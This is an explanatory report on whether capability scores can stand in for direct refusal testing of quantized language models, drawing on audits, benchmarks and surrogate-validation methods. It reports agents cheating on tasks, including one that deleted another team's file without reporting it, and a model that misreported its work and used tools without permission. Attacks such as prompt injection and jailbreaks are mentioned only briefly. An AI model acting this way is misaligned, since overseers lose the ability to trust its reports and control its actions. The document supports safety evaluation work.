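A perplexity check needs only a public text and the two models. A refusal test also needs a method for labelling the replies, and the result can depend heavily on which method the tester chooses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected replies from 13 open models to the prompts of five safety benchmarks, then scored every reply by each benchmark's method. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own method labelled 97 percent of the replies unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method labelled about 12 percent of the same replies unsafe.

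A developer comparing a copy with its original can avoid much of this problem by using the same judge for both, but some of it may remain if the copy has been fine-tuned. The three models whose safety ranks varied most across the tests had all been fine-tuned for a specialist field, and the rank of one finance model spanned 9 positions. Its developer could have made it look safe or unsafe relative to the other models by choosing which test to use.

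The cost argument is weaker now that refusal tests can be short. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 prompts, one for each factor, which together used less than 2 percent of the original prompts. Each test estimated its factor more accurately than 25 randomly chosen prompts did, though only slightly so for contextual harm. They also tried adaptive tests, which choose each prompt based on the model's earlier replies. About ten prompts were enough to estimate scores on several benchmarks and rank the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97 to 99 percent.

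Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to detect changes caused by fine-tuning or quantization. But they chose the prompts to tell different models apart, and a modified copy is usually much closer to its original than one released model is to another. With 40 prompts per benchmark, they could distinguish 99.5 percent of the 8,911 possible pairs of models. Of the other 41 pairs, 24 were two versions or sizes of a model from the same company.

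The models in each of those 41 pairs had similar estimated abilities on all eight benchmarks, yet the typical pair received different labels on 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, since a model doesn't always give the same reply twice. But a developer who needs a copy to refuse particular requests can't tell whether it still does from a matching average, even on a safety benchmark.

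### The European rule on similar models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows some inference from one model to another. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for the large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. The European Commission says only a small number of companies are in this group, so the rule would not normally concern a developer who compresses a model with eight billion weights to run on a laptop.

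Companies that sign the Code must normally have independent outside experts evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exceptions for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and for companies that can demonstrate that their model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply with the Code. Comparable benchmark performance is part of that demonstration but isn't sufficient. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies also don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if the model meets the criteria for "similarly safe or safer".

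The rule gives some support to relying on a comparison with an earlier model, but the Code also requires evidence that the reference model complies. A quality gate compares a copy with its original without requiring any evidence that the original is safe. Both exceptions are about outside scrutiny (who evaluates the model and what the company publishes), so using them does not show that a company's own safety tests are unnecessary.

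Benchmark scores are also better evidence about some of these risks than about refusal. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models had much more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model is no more capable than its reference model, it probably can't give a malicious user much more help. Steady or lower scores are therefore some evidence about how much harm the model could do if it complied with a harmful request, but they don't measure how often it would comply.

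### From differences between models to changes in one model

Highly capable models can behave very differently from one another. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often using other software. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

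OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same family, in 18.6 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking depends on the behaviour tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

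The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. That interval is far too narrow to explain cheating rates that range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent. Cheating also differs from complying with harmful requests. On Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, where attackers try to get past a model's safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. The gap in percentage points is much smaller than for cheating, but an attempt against Neon was still about four times as likely to succeed.

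Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on general capability, now measures refusal separately. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. The company charts this index against a model's intelligence score so that buyers can look at both.

These comparisons don't refute the shortcut, though, because they have the same limitation as the correlations in *Safetywashing*. Released models differ in size, training data and safety training, whereas a quantized copy differs from its original only in how its weights are stored. The strength of the relationship between capability and refusal across models therefore doesn't show whether quantization will change the two together.

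An invented example shows how completely the two questions can come apart. Three developers each release a model and a 4-bit copy of it:

| Developer (invented figures) | Benchmark average of both versions | Refusal rate of the original | Refusal rate of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70% | 58% |
| B | 60 | 80% | 68% |
| C | 70 | 90% | 78% |

Benchmark average and refusal correlate perfectly within the three originals and within the three copies, and the correlation across all six models is still 0.81. Yet each copy scores 12 points lower on refusal than its original, with the same benchmark average. Someone who studied only released models might conclude that capability predicts refusal very well, and every quality gate based on that conclusion would approve a hidden-danger case.

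Spearman's correlation also uses only the models' rank order on each measure, so even from a correlation of 100 percent, a developer could not infer how many points of refusal correspond to one point of capability.

Ren and colleagues give a real example of a metric that behaves differently across models than within one. The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. It improves if the model answers more questions correctly or becomes better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy more closely. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. But when researchers try different ways to calibrate a single model, its accuracy may hardly change, and the Brier score can then be a good measure of calibration. The correlation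 across models would be a poor guide to what the score measures in that experiment.

To find out what a modification does, testers have to compare original models with their modified copies, as Kadadekar did. Among compressed copies, higher quality goes with more refusal in some model families and less in others.

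## The case for testing safety directly after every modification

A developer who skips the refusal test assumes that capability scores will fall whenever refusal does. Kadadekar's audit tests this assumption most directly for quantized models, because it measured quality and safety in the same copies. Several copies lost many of their refusals while their quality scores held or rose. Supporters of direct testing need only a few such copies to make their case, because a rule for skipping safety tests has to work for whichever copy a developer is about to release.

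### How the audit worked

Kadadekar used six open models from four families: Llama 3.2 with one and three billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and seven billion, Mistral 7B, and Phi-2. The audit compared versions of each model at up to six levels of compression in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, from about eight bits per weight down to about two. It also included 11 copies made with two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. AWQ protects the weights that most affect the model's output on sample text, and GPTQ rounds weights in stages, adjusting the remaining ones to offset earlier rounding errors.

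The study covered 51 combinations of model and format. Six of these were reference versions, and the other 45 were each compared with a reference. The reference was the 16-bit original where the study had one, and otherwise the most precise copy available. When the reference was a copy, the comparison would miss any refusals that the model had already lost at that precision.

The audit tested every version on two sets of prompts. The 735 quality prompts covered summaries, question answering, code, creative writing, classification and two multiple-choice exams. Besides BERTScore, the audit used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a reply repeats in the same order, and a coherence score based on the meaning of sentences. The 468 safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, common misconceptions and social bias.

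### The hidden-danger cases

Nine copies were hidden-danger cases, meaning that refusal fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality fell by no more than 2. One more was a "near" case, a category that allows quality to fall by up to 5 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
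| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S (about 3 bits) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

BERTScore fails a test of assay sensitivity on these copies, meaning that it does not reliably detect a real difference in safety. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate 68 points lower than its reference model but a higher BERTScore.

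The number of cases depends on the thresholds. If a case required a loss of 15 points of refusal instead of 10, six would remain, all of them AWQ or GPTQ copies. The rule for quality matters more. It accepts any improvement, but a jump of 8 points is strange for a model whose weights have only been rounded, and a careful developer might investigate it. If the gate also flagged rises of more than 2 points, it would catch four of the nine cases, including the three with the largest losses. The other five lost between 12 and 23 points of refusal with almost no change in BERTScore. Those losses are smaller than the headline figure of 68 points, but most developers would still want to know about them before release.

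The smaller losses are also uncertain. Every loss in the table is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests that each refusal rate was measured on 220 prompts. If the two versions' results were independent samples of that size, a 95 percent confidence interval for the loss would extend at most about 9 points either way. A 12-point loss is therefore probably real, but the true loss could be below the 10-point threshold. This uncertainty barely matters for losses of 55 points or more.

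### Which formats lost refusals

The cases were mostly in a few formats. In the GGUF names below, the digit after Q is roughly the number of bits per weight. The "rejected" column shows how many copies Kadadekar would not release after looking at the direct safety results and the judge model's labels.

| Format | Copies | Hidden-danger cases | Near cases | Rejected | Largest change in refusal by judge labels (points) |
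|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 51.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden-danger cases. Two more, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and refusal together, so a quality gate would have stopped them. The remaining two were copies of Qwen2.5 7B, the only model that avoided both problems under both methods. None of the six Q4_K_M copies was a hidden-danger case, even though that format also uses about four bits per weight, so a developer who knows only that a copy is "4-bit" knows little about its risk.

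The last column uses the judge model's labels, while the previous table's losses use the study's direct refusal score, and the two can disagree. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.18 points, so the single hidden-danger case in that format depends on which measure is used. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses appear on both measures.

No hidden-danger case appeared among the 22 GGUF copies at four bits or more. This is the audit's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to skip some tests, but 22 is a small number. Even if the copies were a random sample, a true rate of up to about 13 percent would be compatible with finding none. For Q4_K_M alone, with six copies, the limit is about 39 percent. Kadadekar therefore calls Q5_K_M only a "conservative review floor". One Q4_K_M copy was rejected, so that format is not approved in general.

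The audit rejected 14 of the 45 copies. A quality gate with a 2-point tolerance would have approved at least nine of those 14 if they include all nine hidden-danger cases, as the counts for each format suggest.

### Correlations that change sign

A quality score could still be useful if it usually moved in the same direction as refusal. Kadadekar tested this by calculating, within each model, the correlation between a quality score and a safety score across the model's compressed versions. The audit covered 36 pairings of scores, some using the scores themselves and others using changes from the reference. In every pairing, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. BERTScore and ROUGE-L each correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three. Coherence correlated positively with refusal in two models and negatively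 in four.

A single correlation across all the versions would hide these differences, as an invented example shows:

| Version (invented figures) | Model X, quality | Model X, refusal rate | Model Y, quality | Model Y, refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 70 | 90% | 50 | 40% |
| 4-bit | 71 | 80% | 48 | 30% |
| 3-bit | 72 | 70% | 46 | 20% |

Quality and refusal have a correlation of 0.96 across all six versions because X scores higher than Y on both measures. The two measures fall together in the versions of Y, but in the versions of X, quality rises as refusal falls. A developer who trusted the pooled correlation would therefore release the 3-bit copy of X, even though its refusal rate is 20 points lower than the original's.

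This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in combined data disappears or reverses within the individual groups. In the strictest version, it reverses in every group. Kadadekar uses the name more loosely, for cases where the relationship differs between groups. In either case, the combined relationship may not hold for the particular model a developer is compressing.

The mixed signs are weaker evidence than "36 out of 36" suggests. Each correlation is based on only a handful of versions. With seven versions, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be negative. Six models are also likely to show mixed signs by chance. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All six would then agree in only one of every 32 pairings on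 average, and about 35 of the 36 would have mixed signs. Even with a true correlation of 0.5 in every model and seven versions of each, more than half of the pairings would have mixed signs.

The even split between positive and negative correlations for BERTScore is more informative. If the true correlation with refusal were 0.5 in all six models, three or more of the measured correlations would be negative only about 4 percent of the time. The results are therefore evidence against a consistent positive relationship, but they don't establish that the true correlation is negative in any particular model. Kadadekar similarly calls the signs a "directional screen" and treats the hidden-danger copies as the decisive evidence.

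The audit's quality scores did not include perplexity, the metric that quantization software most often reports. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured the perplexity of compressed copies on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts, rather than on the text such software uses. One 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B had about 15 percent higher perplexity than the original, and another, in the MXFP4 format, had about 30 percent higher. Kaya then gave each version harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether it would continue. The first copy produced harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original, while the MXFP4 copy showed no significant change. A strict perplexity limit would have rejected both copies, but a developer who used perplexity to choose between them would have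 picked the one that had become less safe. Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each build with its original.

### The argument from cost

Medical investigators use surrogates mainly because the outcomes they care about take years to appear. The torcetrapib investigators, for example, planned a trial of more than four years, and could learn whether the drug killed people only by giving it to them. A refusal test of a language model takes hours, and testers can observe a failure directly without exposing any user to it.

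Kadadekar's records show that skipping the safety test would save little. Generating the replies for the safety tests took about 35 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the type of chip that runs these models), and labelling them with the judge model took another 15, which is about one hour for each of the 51 versions. About half of the prompts in those runs were extra capability questions, so a test with only the safety prompts would have taken less time. The quality tests took about 40 hours. Kadadekar rented a GPU for the larger models at 77 cents an hour. At that price, the safety test of an average version would cost less than a dollar.

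These figures leave out the work of choosing prompts and checking the judge, which a company has to do at least once. But an independent researcher without outside funding carried out the project, including preliminary experiments, with about 150 hours of GPU time and $25 in fees for a second judge model. Someone who can afford to compress a model and measure its quality can usually afford to test its refusals too. Kadadekar therefore recommends running the two kinds of test in parallel, so that nobody delays or shortens the safety test because of a good quality score. The study also offers an index of changes in refusal wording that takes little work to compute, but only to help decide which copies to test directly first.

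### Behaviour that is expensive to test

The cost argument is much weaker for AI agents, which may work on a task for hours and misbehave only rarely. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that a modification had doubled that rate, the tester would need about 23,500 runs of each version. Each run might take an hour of computing and need its own simulated workplace, whereas testing a model on a list of harmful requests takes only one short reply per run.

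Misbehaviour can also be hard to notice after it has happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about a hack of the AI company Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models until a week afterwards. OpenAI paused new training for two weeks and added more monitoring of its agents. A spokesperson said the release of another model, GPT-6 Astra, had slipped by some weeks, partly because of that pause and partly because the company took extra time to make sure the model was safe. We can't tell from the delay what the tests cost, but even a well-funded company can need weeks for this kind of safety work.

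When safety tests are expensive, a surrogate becomes more attractive but no more accurate. Validating a benchmark score as a surrogate for rare agent behaviour would require running the expensive tests on many modifications and comparing the results with the scores. Until then, a developer who can't afford the full test could do a smaller number of runs in the riskiest situations. This would be better than using a general benchmark because it would measure the behaviour itself, though with wide uncertainty intervals.

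A recent decision by OpenAI suggests that capability scores would also be a poor substitute for safety tests of agents. In September 2026, the company scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers raised in internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

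The improvement and the problem may be connected. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence raises scores on long tasks, but it can also lead an agent to continue when it should stop and ask. A gate based only on lost capability would have approved the model. The case shows a release decision based on direct tests, but it offers no evidence about quantization, because GPT-6.1 Astra is a new version, not a compressed copy, and its faults were dishonesty and overstepping, not a failure to refuse.

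OpenAI had already made such tests a routine requirement. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a "blocking" alignment evaluation before anyone in the company uses a model. The company also repeats jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that the model still resists them. Software engineers call this regression testing, and they do it after each change because changing one part of a program can affect other parts.

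### How far the evidence reaches

Kadadekar's six models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest have about seven billion weights. The audit doesn't show whether a model ten or a hundred times larger would lose refusals in the same way, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results even to models with 13 billion weights without a matching study. The prompts were in English, and each test ended after one reply. A copy might pass such a test and still stop refusing harmful requests in a longer conversation or another language. That would strengthen the case for direct testing, but it would also mean this test was too narrow. Both judges were language models, so they may have shared mistakes that a human reader would have caught.

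The audit also covers only quantization. Testing after every modification, including fine-tuning, pruning and merging, is a reasonable precaution, but evidence for it must come from other studies.

Within those limits, the audit supports the conclusion that "retained quality cannot waive direct safety evaluation". Kadadekar explicitly doesn't make the stronger claim that quality and safety are never related in compressed models, which would require precise correlations close to zero in model after model. Some of the results suggest that they can be related. BERTScore and refusal moved together in three of the six models, and both fell in the two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Quality checks can therefore catch some unsafe copies, and the audit doesn't settle whether a score could be dependable within a narrower group, such as GGUF copies with five or more bits per weight.

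## The case for validating a metric for one class of modifications

A capability score that fails to predict refusal across quantized models in general might still predict it reliably for a narrower group of them. A developer could find out by measuring both the score and refusal in many past modifications from that group and checking how closely changes in the score predict changes in refusal. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, developed this method for products that use language models, but the outcomes in that work are user actions, such as clicking on a headline, rather than refusals. The work therefore offers a way to validate a metric for refusal but no evidence that any metric would pass.

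The running example is a customer-support agent. Its developers often change it, such as by rewriting its instructions. They can score each change offline by using a judge model to estimate what share of sample replies correctly resolve the customer's problem. They can also run an A/B test, in which some customers get the old version and others get the new one, and count the problems that stay solved for seven days without human help. The A/B test measures what the company cares about but takes longer, so the company wants to know which changes it can release based on the offline score alone.

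### Four levels of validity

People who call a test valid may be making any of four claims:

| Level | Evidence in an AI product | Equivalent for capability and refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge model and people agree about individual replies | The judge model and people agree about which replies are refusals |
| Cross-system | A benchmark ranks different models as people do | Released models with higher benchmark scores refuse more often |
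| Unit | Within one experiment, a change affects each user's outcome only through the score | Within one modification, refusal of each prompt changes only through quality |
| Trial | Across many changes, effects on the score predict effects on the outcome | Across many modifications, effects on a capability metric predict effects on refusal |

According to Schultzberg, developers usually collect evidence at the output and cross-system levels, but a release decision depends on evidence at the trial level. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found between capability and safety benchmarks are cross-system evidence.

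Even agreement measured on model outputs can mislead. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a score meant to detect when one model refuses a request and another does not. The score used the first 50 characters of each reply. It agreed almost perfectly with a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters (0.985 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but did only slightly better than chance against a judgment of the complete replies (0.592).

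A few numbers show how Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. In the first construction, these four kinds of change are equally common:

| Effect on the score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only by raising the score, so Prentice's conditions hold within every experiment. But half of the changes that raise the score by 1 help users and half harm them, and the same is true of changes that raise it by 2, so a developer can't tell from the size of the rise whether a change helps or harms users.

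In the second construction, each change adds the same amount to the score and the outcome, so trial-level prediction is perfect, but each measurement has its own random noise for every user. Conditional independence fails because, of two users with the same score, the one on the new version has a better expected outcome than the one on the old version. The change raised that user's expected outcome, while noise lowered the score.

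### Correcting for noise in past results

A record of past changes contains estimates, not true effects. The offline score comes from a limited number of sample replies and the outcome from a limited number of users. Noise in either measurement makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed R² = true R² × (share of the variance in measured score effects that is real) × (the same share for outcome effects)

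In the support-agent example, true effects on the score have a variance of 4 across changes, and noise adds 1. True effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the company will observe

0.6 × 4/5 × 0.09/0.18 = 0.24

A developer could easily dismiss a useful metric because its R-squared is only 0.24. Investigators can usually correct for noise because they report each estimate's standard error. For each measurement, they subtract the average noise variance from the observed variance, which turns 5 back into 4 and 0.18 back into 0.09. The covariance, 0.465 here, needs no correction if the two measurements have independent errors. R-squared is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, so it rises from 0.24 to 0.60.

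Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes with a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53, though a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17. The correction removes only random error, so it does not help if the judge model is more lenient with one version than the other.

Two other problems could easily affect a record of refusal tests. The first is that if both measurements use the same data, their errors are correlated, and even a correlation of 0.3 made a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 0.86. A developer who computed perplexity on the same harmful requests as the refusal test might have this problem. The second is that the record may already have been filtered. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had passed an offline check, the remaining scores may vary less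 than the noise that the correction subtracts, and a true R-squared of 0.6 can then be estimated as 1. Developers who tested refusal only in copies that had passed a quality check have this kind of record, and they can correct the estimate only if they know what the filtering rule was.

### Release, drop or test

Schultzberg uses the corrected figures to derive a rule for handling each new change. The company releases the change if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10 percent, drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10 percent, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

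In the running example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05. The predicted effect on the outcome, for a measured score change of x points, is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

and true effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. If the score rises by 2.94 points, the prediction is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. In a normal distribution, that leaves exactly a 10 percent chance of no benefit. The company therefore releases changes that score above 2.94, drops those below −3.02, and tests everything in between. The upper limit is a version of the surrogate threshold effect, with a 10 percent risk in place of a 95 percent prediction interval.

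Even with an R-squared of 0.6, the rule lets the company release only 14 percent of changes and drop 6 percent without testing, so it still has to test four out of five. With an R-squared of 0.9, it would still have to test more than half.

These limits also assume that the company knows the true averages and variances. In Schultzberg's simulations, with a target of 5 percent and limits estimated from records of 100 past changes, an average of 3.3 percent of released changes failed to help, but the rate exceeded the target for one record in five. With 400 past changes, the rate exceeded the target for only 6 percent of records. The highest rate for any record, across all record sizes, was 16.8 percent.

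Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of A/B tests on its headlines. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. The judge model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked. The effects on both measures were estimated fairly precisely, so noise could obscure only about a third of the relationship, but the corrected R-squared was only 0.023. The threshold for release was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes had to go to an A/B test.

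A clear headline may get fewer clicks than one that withholds the point, so the weak relationship is not surprising. The trial partly supports the method, because a poor surrogate led to more testing rather than to bad releases. But it also suggests that a score for one quality is unlikely to predict a quite different one.

### Choosing the class before looking at the data

All of these figures describe a class of changes, and the choice of class can create a relationship that does not exist. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes. Within each, effects on the score and the outcome are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, so the pooled R-squared is

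9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The score distinguishes the two classes but doesn't show which changes within a class are good. A developer who pooled carefully quantized 8-bit copies with crudely quantized 2-bit ones could get a similarly strong correlation, but it would not help them find the 8-bit copy that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

In a less extreme simulation, classes with R-squared values of 0.72 and 0.02 had a pooled value of 0.27. When the company applied the pooled rule to the weaker class, 10.6 percent of the changes it released failed to help, compared with a target of 5 percent. Schultzberg concludes that a team must define its classes before estimating anything. A team that tries several groupings and keeps the one with the best correlation will partly be selecting for luck.

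The team can check that the slope is similar in every subgroup it can identify and that the fitted line predicts held-out cases, but both checks can miss a hidden subgroup. When one change in five came from an unrecognised group with a weaker relationship, the method estimated the overall R-squared accurately, but 26 percent of the released changes failed to help, compared with a limit of 10 percent.

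A class may have to be very narrow. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Deploy*, tested a similar three-way rule on quantized models that control robots. They gave the original and each compressed copy the same recorded observations and measured how far their chosen actions differed. They also ran a few copies through complete simulated tasks. The largest difference in a copy that still performed acceptably became the limit for accepting new copies, and the smallest difference in a degraded copy became the limit for rejecting them. Copies between the two limits needed the complete test.

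The rule correctly decided 21 of 28 new copies of two models and deferred the other seven, one of which had lost 33 points of task success. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can validate a measurement that takes little compute for one class of quantized models. However, only 13 of the decisions were acceptances, and 13 correct acceptances are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 21 percent. Each class consisted of copies of a single model doing a particular set of tasks, and the limits did not carry over between models. The acceptance limit for one model was more than four times as high as for the other. The measurement was also much more closely related to task success than perplexity is to refusal. For refusal, a closer equivalent would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a copy and its original on harmful requests.

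### Audits once the rule is in use

A company that adopts the rule stops running A/B tests on high-scoring changes. It then collects outcomes only for changes with middling scores, and Schultzberg proves that no analysis of those outcomes alone can test whether the released changes still help users. The remedy is to run the A/B test anyway on a random share of the changes that the rule would release. The share has to be random because a company that tested only suspicious changes would learn little about the rest.

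Schultzberg simulated a company whose offline score became misleading partway through. Score gains beyond 2 points began to go with worse outcomes, as might happen if developers learned to tailor their changes to the judge model. The company kept releasing about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31 percent of those releases failed to help, three times the promised rate. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs, while auditing 40 percent of releases revealed it in 96 percent.

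Quality gates have the same weakness. A developer who skips the refusal test for every copy that passes the gate has no refusal data on the copies people use, and would not notice if the quality metric stopped predicting refusal for a new model family or a new version of the quantization software.

### A validation set for refusal

Suppose a developer wants to validate a benchmark average for 4-bit quantization of small chat models. Nobody has published such a validation set, but Schultzberg's assumptions imply most of what it would have to contain:

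| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Class | The range of model sizes, the quantization methods and the software, all fixed in advance |
| Copies | Every copy made, including those that a quality gate would have stopped |
| Effect on capability | The change in the exact metric that the gate will use, with its standard error |
| Effect on refusal | The change in refusal rate on harmful requests, with its standard error |
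| Harmless prompts | The change in over-refusal |
| 8-bit control | A copy of each model that should behave almost like the original |
| Damaged control | A copy known to have lost its refusals, to check that the refusal test can detect a loss |

The developer should leave the damaged control out of the correlation so that it does not inflate the result.

Kaya's study of three chat models with three to four billion weights is a good template for individual rows. It gives each copy and its original the same requests, reports the shift in the rate with an interval, and sets a margin of 5 points for calling two versions equivalent. It also uses 8-bit copies as a control. In one test with 562 harmful requests, these copies received different labels from their originals on 3 to 10 percent of the prompts, but their overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points. A similar number of changed labels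 in a 4-bit copy is therefore not evidence of damage.

Defining the class is harder. One of Kaya's 4-bit copies became less safe, but a 4-bit copy of another model complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than its original, so Kaya warns against generalising to 4-bit chat models as a class. Results can also differ between 4-bit formats of the same model. The developer may therefore need a separate validation set for each quantization method, or even for each model family.

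The number of copies also matters less than the number of original models. Schultzberg assumes that each past change is an independent draw from the class. Ten 4-bit copies of one model share the same training, including safety training, so they provide much less information than copies of ten different models. Kadadekar's 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies come from only six models. Even with 100 independent changes, one record in five still missed its target.

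At the prices Kadadekar paid, a developer could assemble several hundred rows for a few hundred dollars, but prices that low also reduce the need for a surrogate.

### Asking about a margin

Schultzberg's rule limits the chance that a change fails to help. A developer who compresses a model instead needs to limit the chance that refusal has fallen by more than a set margin. To do this, the developer can replace zero in the formula with minus the margin.

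The margin can determine whether the metric is useful. In the earlier invented example of eight compressed copies, a copy with an unchanged benchmark average had a predicted refusal loss of 2 points. Given the scatter around that prediction, its actual loss has about a 26 percent chance of exceeding a 5-point margin. A copy would have to score about 1.3 points higher than the original on the benchmarks to reduce that risk to 10 percent, and none of the eight did. With a 10-point margin, the developer could accept copies that had lost up to about 0.6 benchmark points at the same 10 percent risk.

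A margin also changes what counts as passing a direct refusal test. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) contrast two rules for replacing a model. The first is to release the new model unless the data show that it is worse by more than the margin. The second, a non-inferiority test, is to release it only if the data rule out a loss that large. Under the first rule, a noisier test makes a bad copy more likely to pass. Suppose that a copy truly refuses 20 points less often, the margin is 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. This copy passes the first rule about 56 percent of the time and the second less than 0.1 percent of the time.

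The gap is wider when the margin applies to many categories at once, such as different kinds of harmful request. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model with 32 categories and 512 examples in each, where one category was slightly beyond its margin. The first rule released the model in 99.7 percent of trials, because it required stronger evidence of harm in each category to avoid false alarms across all 32. The second released it in 2.6 percent. But the stricter rule needs a lot of data. On a small public dataset of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, even when the new one was better on average.

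The size of the losses also matters because Schultzberg's formula assumes that effects follow a normal distribution. Some of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies lost more than 50 points of refusal and others far less, which looks more like a mixture of groups than a single bell curve. In simulation, the rule released far too many bad changes when the effects came from a hidden mixture.

### What safety researchers have validated so far

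The closest existing work is an index that Kadadekar built from the wording of refusals. It compares a copy with its reference on four features: how often replies begin with the most common opening, how many of the openings are unique, how evenly replies are spread across openings, and how long refusals are. The index put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group, which included none of the ten hidden-danger and near cases. This was still true when Kadadekar recalculated the index for each copy using only the other 44.

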